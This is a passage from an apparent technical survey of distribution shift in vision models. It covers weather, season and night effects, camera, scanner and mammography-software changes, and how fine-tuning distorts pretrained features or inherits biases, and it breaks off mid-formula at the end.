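A model that does badly at night may have seen too few night images, or the images may simply contain less information. More training data can cure the first problem but not the second. To tell them apart, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divide one error by another:

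relative error = error on season B after training on season A / error on season B after training on season B

A ratio of 1 means that a model trained on season A does as well on season B as a model trained on season B itself, however hard season B is to predict. The study used 336 climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for parts of a climate simulation, each trained on one season in one region. The ratio tended to rise with the difference between the two seasons' data. For a few outputs it was below 1, meaning that the emulator trained on the other season predicted them better than the one trained on the season being tested.

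The same comparison is possible for street scenes. ACDC, a widely used test set described in *ICM* (2026), has 4,006 street images split evenly between night, fog, rain and snow. Models must assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The usual score is mean IoU, the IoU averaged over the classes, as a percentage. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports one model's results after fine-tuning on clear images from the same collection and after fine-tuning on all conditions.

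| Test images | Tuned on clear images | Tuned on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Fog | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Snow | 77.0 | 82.5 |
| Night | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| All together | 75.1 | 78.3 |

In the first column, the model scores only 1.6 points lower on snow than in clear weather. Suitable training raises its snow score by 5.6 points, so unfamiliarity with snow was lowering its score by much more than the first comparison suggests. At night the model scores 20.8 points lower than in clear weather, and training on night images recovers only 4.3 of those points, so most of the night loss seems to come from the difficulty of the images.

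*LiDSeg* (2026) also found that its models did worst at night, with a mean IoU of 54.9 to 56.0, even though they had trained on all of ACDC's conditions. One reason it gives is that fog, rain and snow mostly scatter and weaken light by similar amounts in each colour channel, which makes them easier to correct together.

Models trained only on clear-weather street scenes have become much better at handling snow, fog and night. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares methods trained on Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset, and tested on ACDC. Scores rose from 49.6 with a 2018 method to 75.3 with the paper's own method in snow, from 63.8 to 83.7 in fog, and from 21.2 to 57.9 at night. Almost all of the gain at night had come by 2024, when another method scored 57.4.

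Unfamiliarity with night images matters more for other models. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a small detector that draws boxes around cars, people and traffic lights. Each training set had 40,000 real driving images, and only the share of night images varied. On night images, the detector's mean average precision (a score for both finding and naming objects) was 31.8% with no night images in training, 41.9% with 5,000 and 45.5% with 20,000. Replacing an eighth of the day images with night images therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that came from replacing half. Xu's detector may have had more to learn from night images because it was much smaller than the ACDC model, which builds on a network pretrained on a very large image collection.

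The loss in performance depends on the task as well as the condition. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to vary weather and time of day, but not season. They trained several kinds of model on clear daytime scenes. Rain cut the score for labelling every pixel from 83.6 to 54.6, but the score for detecting objects only from 46.9 to 41.3. Both scores were lowest at night, at 42.8 and 15.4 respectively. Models trained and tested on real images showed a similar trend. These losses were measured on models of that time, and the ACDC results suggest that current models lose less.

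### Several changes at once

Real conditions often change together, for instance when the first snow falls at night. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied such combined changes using models that steer a simulated car from camera images. They describe each drive by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They train a model under one combination, such as a dry summer day on a rural road with cars, then test it with exactly one, two or three factors changed. A drive succeeds if the car stays on course for 200 simulator steps, or just under seven seconds.

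The table compares the average drop across their models with the drop for one summer-trained model that uses features from a large pretrained network.

| Change from training conditions | Average drop (%) | One pretrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2 | 39.4 |
| Day to night | 31.0 | 7.9 |
| Summer to spring | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6 | 3.4 |
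| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6 | 15.2 |

Dry weather to rain was the mildest single change, with an average drop of 6.9%.

Mallak and Maalouf also warn that a change of season can have a drastic effect, and report an 84.6% drop from autumn to spring. This is weak evidence about seasons in general, because the only autumn-trained model they name was trained on a single recorded drive. Their detailed results for summer-trained models show no comparable drop. The pretrained model in the table succeeded 99.1% of the time even on snowy winter days, where both season and weather had changed. These results don't rule out a large loss for an autumn-trained model.

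Two changes together sometimes did less harm than their separate effects predicted, and sometimes much more. If the effects of city streets and darkness were independent, the pretrained model would have succeeded in about 56% of urban night drives (60.6% × 92.1%). It succeeded in 84.8%, compared with 60.6% in the city by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again. However, their simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, so the night route may have been an easier road. By contrast, changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81%, compared with 31% for the change to night alone.

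This means that testing robustness thoroughly takes many drives. Two scenes, four seasons, three kinds of weather, two times of day and two kinds of road user make 96 combinations, though some, such as snow in summer, rarely occur. Testing each factor separately takes far fewer drives but can miss the pair of conditions that together reduce performance most.

Training in a harder season may help. Among three otherwise similar models, the one trained on snowy winter days succeeded in 98% of drives with one factor changed, versus 77% for the spring model and 65% for the summer model. However, each model faced a different set of changes, and across all the changed conditions the summer model did slightly better than the winter model (52.4% versus 50.9%).

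### When the season matters little

The effect of season depends on what the model has to recognise. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a model that maps crops and other land cover from three satellite images taken months apart. At eight sites, they moved the three image dates out of the local growing season but kept the place, year and reference map the same. Accuracy fell at every site. At Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 76% to 10%, while the model's average confidence fell only from 78% to 57%. At Thizy in France, one of the two sites where the dates had moved least, accuracy fell from 56% to 53%.

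Nearly all the loss in performance was on crops. Outside the growing season, F1 scores for crops fell to between 12% and 19% of their normal values, while classes such as open water, natural vegetation and built-up land kept between 66% and 93% of theirs. Many crops look alike on any one day and differ mainly in when they sprout, ripen and disappear, whereas a lake is recognisable on a single date. The same calendar dates can also fall in a different season after a move, so a user who took the model from Illinois to Argentina and kept the dates would be mapping crops in the opposite season.

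A change of year matters little if plants grow on a similar schedule in both years. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) tested crop models trained on 2023 images on 2022 images of the same three areas. Models trained on 2022 data were better in every case, but the best transferred models came close at the two sites where vegetation and moisture had followed similar curves in both years. They did less well at the third, where growth had differed.

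Exact dates can matter less when a model's inputs summarise a whole year. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes a classifier that receives 64 numbers computed by a pretrained model for each place and year. Moving the classifier from one year to another usually lowered its performance by only a fraction of a percentage point. The test reused the same locations and did not examine changed crop calendars, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in a year with a very late spring.

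### How a yearly average hides the loss

In the Warsaw study, the twelve monthly IoU scores average 0.369. December's score is less than half the summer level, but leaving it out would raise the average by only 0.018, to 0.387.

An average over images can hide even more, because bad conditions also make data scarce. Clouds rule out many winter images, and only six of the 65 Warsaw dates were in December or January. In the ACDC street-scene results above, the model tuned on clear images scored 75.1 over all conditions, just 3.5 points below its clear-weather score, although it scored more than 20 points lower at night. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a single overall fall from 81.9 to 61.9 for the move from Cityscapes to ACDC, which does not separate the loss at night from the loss in fog.

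Separate scores for each month or condition would reveal these losses, which matter because bad conditions cluster in time. Someone who uses the December model in December gets a month of maps with an IoU of around 0.17, whatever the average for the year.

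## Changes of camera, scanner and other sensors

A new camera changes every image a model receives, even if the place, the season and the objects stay the same. This is covariate shift, and unlike the shift caused by poor winter images, it persists when the season changes.

### How a sensor shapes the data

A camera's position determines its viewpoint, including which objects hide others. Its resolution determines how many pixels cover each object. A pedestrian who is 40 pixels tall in one camera's images is 20 pixels tall in images from a camera with half the resolution, and much of the fine texture is lost.

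The sensor then turns light into numbers. Gain multiplies every reading, and offset adds a constant. *RawVLA* (2026), which tests robot-control models on altered camera images, explains that exposure time and electronic gain set the signal's strength before the camera digitises it. Changing the exposure by one step doubles or halves the signal, and areas that exceed the sensor's range all come out equally bright. Noise comes partly from random variation in how much light arrives and partly from the electronics. Brightening a dark image amplifies the noise along with the signal.

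Finally, software turns the raw readings into a picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps, which include filling in the colours each pixel did not record, correcting the colour balance, removing noise and sharpening. Manufacturers design these steps to please human viewers. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), hardware versions are typically proprietary black boxes with few adjustable settings. Two cameras with the same image chip can therefore produce different pictures, and the buyer may be unable to find out why.

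Other sensors also differ in where they take their measurements. A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser pulses and returns a set of points in space. *GBlobs* (2025) explains that scanners with different numbers of beams and different vertical fields of view produce different patterns of points, which bias a detector towards the kind of scanner it was trained on.

### How a small change spreads through a network

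Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the mean of the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, so the next layer receives values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation, which it uses after training because images may then arrive one at a time.

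Suppose that a layer acts directly on the pixel values and has stored a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. A new sensor has a gain of 1.2 and an offset of 0.1, so it reports 1.2x + 0.1 where the old one reported x. The readings now have a mean of 0.7 and a spread of 0.12, but the layer still subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.1:

new centre = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.1 = +2

new spread = 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2

The next layer was trained on values centred at 0 with a spread of 1. Often the next step sets every negative value to zero. If the values follow a bell curve, this step zeroes half of them with the old sensor but only about 5% with the new one, and the average output rises from 0.40 to 2.02. A second normalisation layer that uses stored figures from the old sensor would turn this output into values centred at about +2.8 with a spread of 2.0, so the error grows as it passes through the network.

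In real networks, each layer combines many values with positive and negative weights, so some of the shifts cancel and others add up. For example, a filter that detects edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels cancels the offset but not the gain.

In this example, replacing the stored figures with 0.7 and 0.12 would restore the original values exactly. Some adaptation methods therefore re-estimate the stored figures from the new sensor's images. Some networks avoid the problem by using layers that recalculate the mean and spread for each input. Neither approach can correct a change of viewpoint or restore lost information. If the sensor's scale ends at 1, every reading that used to be above 0.75 now comes out as 1, which erases the differences between those readings.

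### The same streets from lower cameras

Car makers change the viewpoint whenever they fit the same cameras to a different vehicle. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, measured the effect of this change in isolation. They used a driving simulator to build the CamShift dataset, in which one simulated vehicle carries two sets of six cameras. The first set is positioned as on a typical SUV. The second imitates a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear ones 90 cm closer together, and the left and right ones 20 cm closer together. Both sets record the same traffic and weather at the same moment, with identical lenses and resolution.

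The researchers trained six detectors that use the images to place three-dimensional boxes around cars, people and other road users. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which here counts a box as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true position. The score is an average over distance limits from 0.5 to 4 metres.

Detectors scored 19.6 points lower on average when trained on one vehicle's cameras and tested on the other's than when trained and tested on the same vehicle's cameras. The loss was similar whichever vehicle's cameras were used for training. The table gives the scores on the subcompact car's cameras.

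| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images re-rendered for the subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

These losses come from training on a different viewpoint, because the detectors in the first column were tested on the same images. Detection is also harder from the lower viewpoint, since nearby cars hide more of the road. Detectors trained and tested on the subcompact's cameras scored about 3.5 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV's.

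Geometry shows why a 50 cm change in camera height can matter so much. Suppose a detector has learned to judge distance by how far below the horizon an object touches the road, using a camera 1.5 metres above the ground. If the camera is lowered to 1 metre, an object 20 metres away touches the road at the same angle below the horizon as an object 30 metres away did before. A detector that relied only on this cue would place the object 10 metres too far away. Real detectors have other cues, such as an object's apparent size, but their position errors still grew. StreamPETR's average error doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and BEVFormer's rose from 0.45 to 0.61 metres.

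StreamPETR lost two thirds of its score and BEVFormer lost a sixth. Embacher and colleagues think this is because the two models handle space differently. BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid. It uses the cameras' known positions and angles to calculate where each cell appears in the images, and collects visual information from there. When the cameras move, the calculation changes but the grid does not. StreamPETR instead starts from a list of possible objects, whose positions are implicit in learned numbers that the network updates layer by layer. These updates can become specific to the camera positions in the training data.

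The other detectors mostly fit this explanation. DETR3D also starts from a list of objects but calculates where each would appear in the images, and its performance loss was between those of StreamPETR and BEVFormer. However, the detectors also differ in other ways. For example, BEVFormer and DETR3D received higher-resolution images than StreamPETR and PETR, so how they handle space may not explain the whole difference.

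### Re-rendering the training data

The researchers also tested a remedy that converts old training data to match the new cameras. For each recorded scene, they trained a neural network to represent the scene in three dimensions, then used it to generate the images the subcompact's cameras would have captured. The original labels still apply because the objects are in the same places. Training took about an hour and a half per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes.

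Detectors trained on the re-rendered images recovered 10.7 points on average, which cut the gap on the subcompact from 18.5 to 7.8 points. StreamPETR gained 27.5 points and BEVFormer only 1.3. But BEVFormer without re-rendering (50.8) still beat StreamPETR with it (44.8), so a developer who can choose the detector may gain more from that choice than from re-rendering the images.

Re-rendering introduces its own mismatch, because the new images contain artefacts and lose some detail. BEVDet seems especially sensitive to this. When the researchers trained it on re-rendered images of the original SUV view, it scored 38.3 on other re-rendered images but only 24.6 on the originals. A version trained on the originals scored 44.2. This sensitivity probably explains why BEVDet gained almost nothing from the remedy.

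The simulator allowed the viewpoint to change while everything else stayed the same, which would be difficult on real roads. But a simulation includes only the effects its developers built into it. In a real fleet, a new vehicle may also have a different windscreen, lens or image-processing chip, and CamShift cannot measure the effects of those differences. Embacher and colleagues also tested the remedy only on reconstructions of simulated streets and leave its use on real recordings to future work.

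### Laser scanners

LiDAR scanners differ in where they are mounted as well as in scanning pattern. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that the vehicles that recorded nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, had a single scanner on the roof, while buses often have scanners at their corners so that the bus blocks less of the view. Detectors optimised for one arrangement often do much worse with another.

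Lee (2026), in *ROSETTA*, tested place recognition with three real scanners on the same streets. A network called an encoder summarises each scan as a list of numbers, called a descriptor. The system then looks for the closest descriptor in a stored map. The score is the share of scans whose closest match is within 25 metres of the true position.

Lee trained an encoder only on scans from a 128-beam Ouster device. It scored 0.967 when the map and the new scans both came from that device. The score fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 when one of them came from a 16-beam Velodyne or a Livox whose scanning pattern never repeats. The recordings were synchronised and the encoder was the same throughout, so the difference in scanners probably caused the drop.

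Descriptors can still be useful when the score is near zero. Each one is a point in a space with many dimensions, and changing the scanner moves the points. For each short stretch of road, Lee estimated a rotation that lines up one scanner's points with the other's. This raised the score to between 0.68 and 0.73 without retraining the encoder. However, the method requires the vehicle's location to within some tens of metres. Plain matching did not use this information, so part of the improvement may come from it.

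Place recognition is an unusually strict test because new descriptors have to match stored ones. Replacing the scanners on a team's vehicles could make its old maps almost useless. Training on more varied scans seems to help. A second encoder, trained on several scanning patterns, scored between 0.81 and 0.89 after the same alignment, although it also had a different design.

Tests that move a detector from one public dataset to another are easier to run but harder to interpret. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) trained CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, on the Argoverse 2 dataset and tested it on nuScenes, where its mean average precision was 3.6. They attribute this to the scanners. Argoverse 2 used two 32-beam scanners that together record about 1.2 million points per second, while nuScenes used one that records about 600,000 and has a shorter range and a different vertical field of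 view.

The scanners are a plausible cause, but this test cannot separate their effect from that of the other differences between the datasets, such as the places and the traffic. The labels are another possible cause. In nuScenes, a "bicycle" includes its rider, and the researchers had to fit the 30 classes of Argoverse 2 to the 18 of nuScenes. They give no score for CenterPoint trained on nuScenes itself, and many of the 18 classes are rare and difficult (the best method in their main comparison, which learned without three-dimensional labels, scored 25.4). The low score therefore shows that the detector failed on nuScenes, but not how much performance it lost in the move.

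### One slide, several scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides, which laboratories increasingly scan so that software can analyse them. A laboratory can compare scanners directly by putting the same slide through each of them. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. If a model gives different answers for the same sample, the difference must come from the scanning, including the scanner's own software. Comparing scans from different hospitals could not isolate this effect, because the patients and the preparation of the slides would differ too.

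Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested such models on specimens imaged with seven scanners and found that their internal representations of a slide depended on the scanner. To reduce this dependence, it adds a training objective that makes representations of the same specimen from different scanners more similar, and those of different specimens from the same scanner less similar.

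A change of scanner may harm a model in ways that the usual test score, the AUC, does not show. If a new scanner halved every score, the ranking and therefore the AUC would not change, but a hospital that acts on scores above 0.5 would no longer act on any of them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of identical slides in which calibration changed with the scanner while the AUC stayed largely stable. Neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness.

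Scanners also interact with the dyes that laboratories use to colour the tissue. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) warns that slides stained in the same way can have different measured colours on different scanners, and recommends that laboratories test stain and scanner together. Across the many tumour classifiers it examined, accuracy had only a weak, inverse relationship with robustness.

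### A software upgrade on mammography machines

In breast screening, an upgrade changed a model's output from one day to the next. NHS Grampian, a Scottish health service, screened women on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Researchers later ran Mia, a commercial AI system, on the images from 55,916 of these screenings between 2016 and 2019, without affecting the women's care. Mia's developer had never evaluated it on this model of machine. At the threshold the developer had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.95.

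A new threshold for the site revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each, although Mia itself had not changed. The images' metadata showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were 8.3–13.2% before the upgrade and 23.8–38.6% after it.

The different dates make this strong evidence, because a change in the season or in who came for screening would have affected all the machines at about the same time. The first human reader's accuracy was about the same before and after, so the images had not become harder for people to read.

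Separate thresholds for the two software versions reduced Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%. It would then have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test data, compared with 261 for the first human reader. However, it would still have recalled more than twice as many women as that reader did.

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's mammography system also had a higher recall rate on the Selenia Dimensions, a newer machine. Two independent systems therefore recalled too many women on the same model. Google's system otherwise performed similarly on machines from three manufacturers, so a new model from a familiar manufacturer caused it more problems than a change of manufacturer did.

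### When a new threshold is not enough

Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate changes, but a substantial change in how a machine acquires its images may require retraining. A Swiss screening programme may have encountered such a substantial change. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial system ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and a threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity overall. Blum and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way.

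| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, women with cancer found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Women flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged at the shared threshold | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Threshold chosen for that machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
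| Cancers flagged at that threshold | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

With the shared threshold, 12 of the 16 missed cancers were in images from the Philips machines, which took only a quarter of the mammograms. The separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without significantly changing the number of cancers found. But the system still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more healthy women.

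Unlike the pathology scanners, these machines each imaged different women, so Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. The average score on the Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others. They suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, which makes the system, told them that most of its roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The system was nevertheless licensed for all three types of machine in the study, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference in scores.

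The size of the loss is uncertain because the Philips mammograms included only 33 cancers. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them, so the figures for the separate thresholds are probably somewhat optimistic.

The same score also means different things on different machines, which is a problem for radiologists who read images from several. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machines but falls below the threshold for concern on the Siemens machines. Blum and colleagues warn that radiologists who don't know this could dismiss a suspicious finding because its score looks low.

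Updating the AI can also shift its scores, even if the imaging machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that developers regularly update commercial systems after regulators clear them. The newer version of one mammography system gave a high-risk score to 689 of 737 cancers found at screening, while the older version did so for 642. Such an update may improve detection, but the hospital still has to check whether it would recall the right number of women using its old threshold.

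## How pretraining and fine-tuning affect the loss

A hospital with a new scanner or a wildlife project with new cameras rarely has enough labelled images to train a large network from scratch, so developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network on the images they have. This tends to raise accuracy on the new task, but how they do it also affects how much accuracy the model loses when it is next moved to a new context.

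### Reusing pretrained features

An image classifier has two parts. Most of its layers form a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), its features. The last layer, the output layer, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = v · g(x)

Developers who reuse a network keep its layers g and replace the output layer's weights v, because the old weights score the old classes. They can then train only v, or train v and all of g together.

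*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pretraining raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. But the fine-tuned network scored only 82% on STL, which has nearly the same classes but takes its images from a different source.

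Pretraining on an unsuitable source can also cause the negative transfer that Pan and Yang warned of. It has occurred if

accuracy on the target after pretraining and fine-tuning < accuracy on the target after training on target data alone

One possible cause is that the source task did not require the network to keep details that the target task needs. ImageNet, for instance, has a single label for all traffic and street signs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) suggests that this could explain why the features of CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web, were 14.7% better for recognising traffic signs than those of the best ImageNet model. This result is evidence that ImageNet is poor preparation for recognising traffic signs, but showing negative transfer would require a comparison with a network trained only on traffic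 signs.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

A fine-tuned model can also keep shortcuts from its pretraining data, even if the new data contain no trace of them. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with logistic regression. For an example with input x and label y, the gradient of the error is

(p − y) x

where p is the model's predicted probability. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of this. If an input is zero in every new example, its weight never changes, so the model keeps whatever weight it had after pretraining.

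To test this in neural networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and pretrained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it for other tasks, using images without the square. Adding the square to test images turned more correct classifications into errors in this network than in one pretrained without the square. The effect was weaker but still present when they fine-tuned all the layers.

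Adding the square at random to images of every class in the new data removed the bias when all the layers were trained. Training only the output layer could not fully remove it, because the features still responded to the square.

A fine-tuned model can inherit biases from pretraining even when no one planted them. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls and chain-like patterns with fences. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and then overlaid these shapes and patterns on test images. The overlays skewed the fine-tuned model's predictions but had little effect on a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

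In another experiment, researchers pretrained a network on face photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, the network was still more likely to classify men as old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men did not remove the bias. A developer who carefully balances a small fine-tuning dataset can therefore still get a biased model, and would have to test for the bias directly.

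### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Training all the layers can remove an inherited bias, but it can also damage features that would have worked in other contexts. Suppose the right answer is y = a + b, where a and b are two properties of an image. Pretraining has produced the perfect feature, g = a + b, and the model is f = v × g, so the right output weight is v = 1. In the fine-tuning data, b is always zero, as it might be if b measured darkness and all the images were taken in daytime.

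Training only the output layer leads to v = 1, and the model is right for every a and b.

Training everything also changes the feature, which becomes g = c × a + d × b, with c and d both starting at 1. If v starts at zero, small training steps raise v and c together until v × c = 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and c = 1.27. But d stays at 1, because b never varies in the training data. The final model is

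f = a + 0.79b

The model is right on every daytime image but underestimates the effect of b by 21%. The size of the error depends on the starting value of v. Starting at v = 2 would give a + 1.82b, which also fits the daytime data perfectly.

The problem arises because v and the feature change at the same time, so developers can avoid it by training the output layer first and then all the layers together. In the example, the first stage ends at v = 1, where the training error is zero, so the second stage changes nothing.

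Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are perfect, full fine-tuning from a random output layer makes errors outside the range of the training data at every point in training, so stopping early does not help. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better in-distribution because it can correct them. Their proof for the two-stage method covers only perfect features, so the evidence that it works in practice is experimental.

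They compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent, and each arrow points from the training data to the test data.

| Test | Output layer only | All layers | Output layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
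| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 85.1 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

Training all the layers did worse than training only the output layer on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were new test sets built to resemble the original data closely, which fits the theory that the damage lies outside the range of the training data. The sketches support the theory less clearly. Training all the layers also did worse on new sketches (84.5% versus 89.4%), perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images.

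The researchers also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning. On one dataset, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. With the two-stage method, both distances were about 20 times smaller.

The two-stage method takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and had the best average in both rows, but it was not the best on every test. On new satellite images of North America, it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the layers. A developer who will only use the model there would do better with ordinary fine-tuning. The advice also depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pretraining method that produced worse features, ordinary fine-tuning could do better out of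 distribution as well.

### Forgetting the original conditions

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate in conditions it originally handled well, which researchers call forgetting. Upadhyay (2025) measured this in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, using Monodepth2, a network that estimates the distance to every point in a street image. The error is the average of |estimate − truth| / truth, so 0.1 means estimates are off by 10% on average.

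Upadhyay took a Monodepth2 model trained on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and fine-tuned separate copies on night, fog and rain images from SHIFT, the simulated dataset by Sun and colleagues.

| Test images | Original | Tuned for night | Tuned for fog | Tuned for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.115 | 0.462 | 0.397 | 0.411 |
| Night (simulated) | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
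| Fog (simulated) | 0.301 | 0.288 | 0.203 | 0.294 |
| Rain (simulated) | 0.281 | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.197 |

Fine-tuning for night conditions cut the error at night by about a fifth but quadrupled it on the original data. A car that received this update for night driving would estimate distances much less accurately during the day.

However, the new images were simulated as well as dark. Every tuned copy beat the original in every simulated condition, including those it had not trained on, but did much worse on real images. Much of what the copies learned may therefore have been how simulated images look. The figures show how severe forgetting can be, but not how much a model would forget if a developer tuned it on real night images from the same cameras.

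### Accuracy on the line

Despite these problems, a model that performs better in-distribution usually also performs better out-of-distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that this pattern was strikingly regular. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the process used to create ImageNet as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels using the original instructions.

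Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. Another suspect was the decade that researchers had spent tuning models against the same test images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The accuracies followed a line:

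new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models almost regained their original scores.

The drop was much larger on ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), a test set built to break the usual links between objects and their surroundings. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Performance fell by 40–45%, even though most of the objects were centred and unobstructed. Here too, models with higher ImageNet scores did better.

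Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how general the pattern is with more than 3,000 models. The relation is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. In a simple mathematical model of two bell-shaped classes, they derived

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

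where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, α is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the classes, and γ is the factor by which it changes their spread. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

The linear fit was nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect line) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. A developer who collects more of the same data can therefore expect some improvement in a new context. The line differs for each pair of contexts, and finding it requires labelled data from both.

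Some shifts show no such linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On tissue images from a hospital missing from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The underspecified models of D'Amour and colleagues similarly had equal test scores but behaved differently elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse out-of-distribution.

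### Effective robustness and CLIP

The line also provides a way to judge whether a method makes models more robust or only more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

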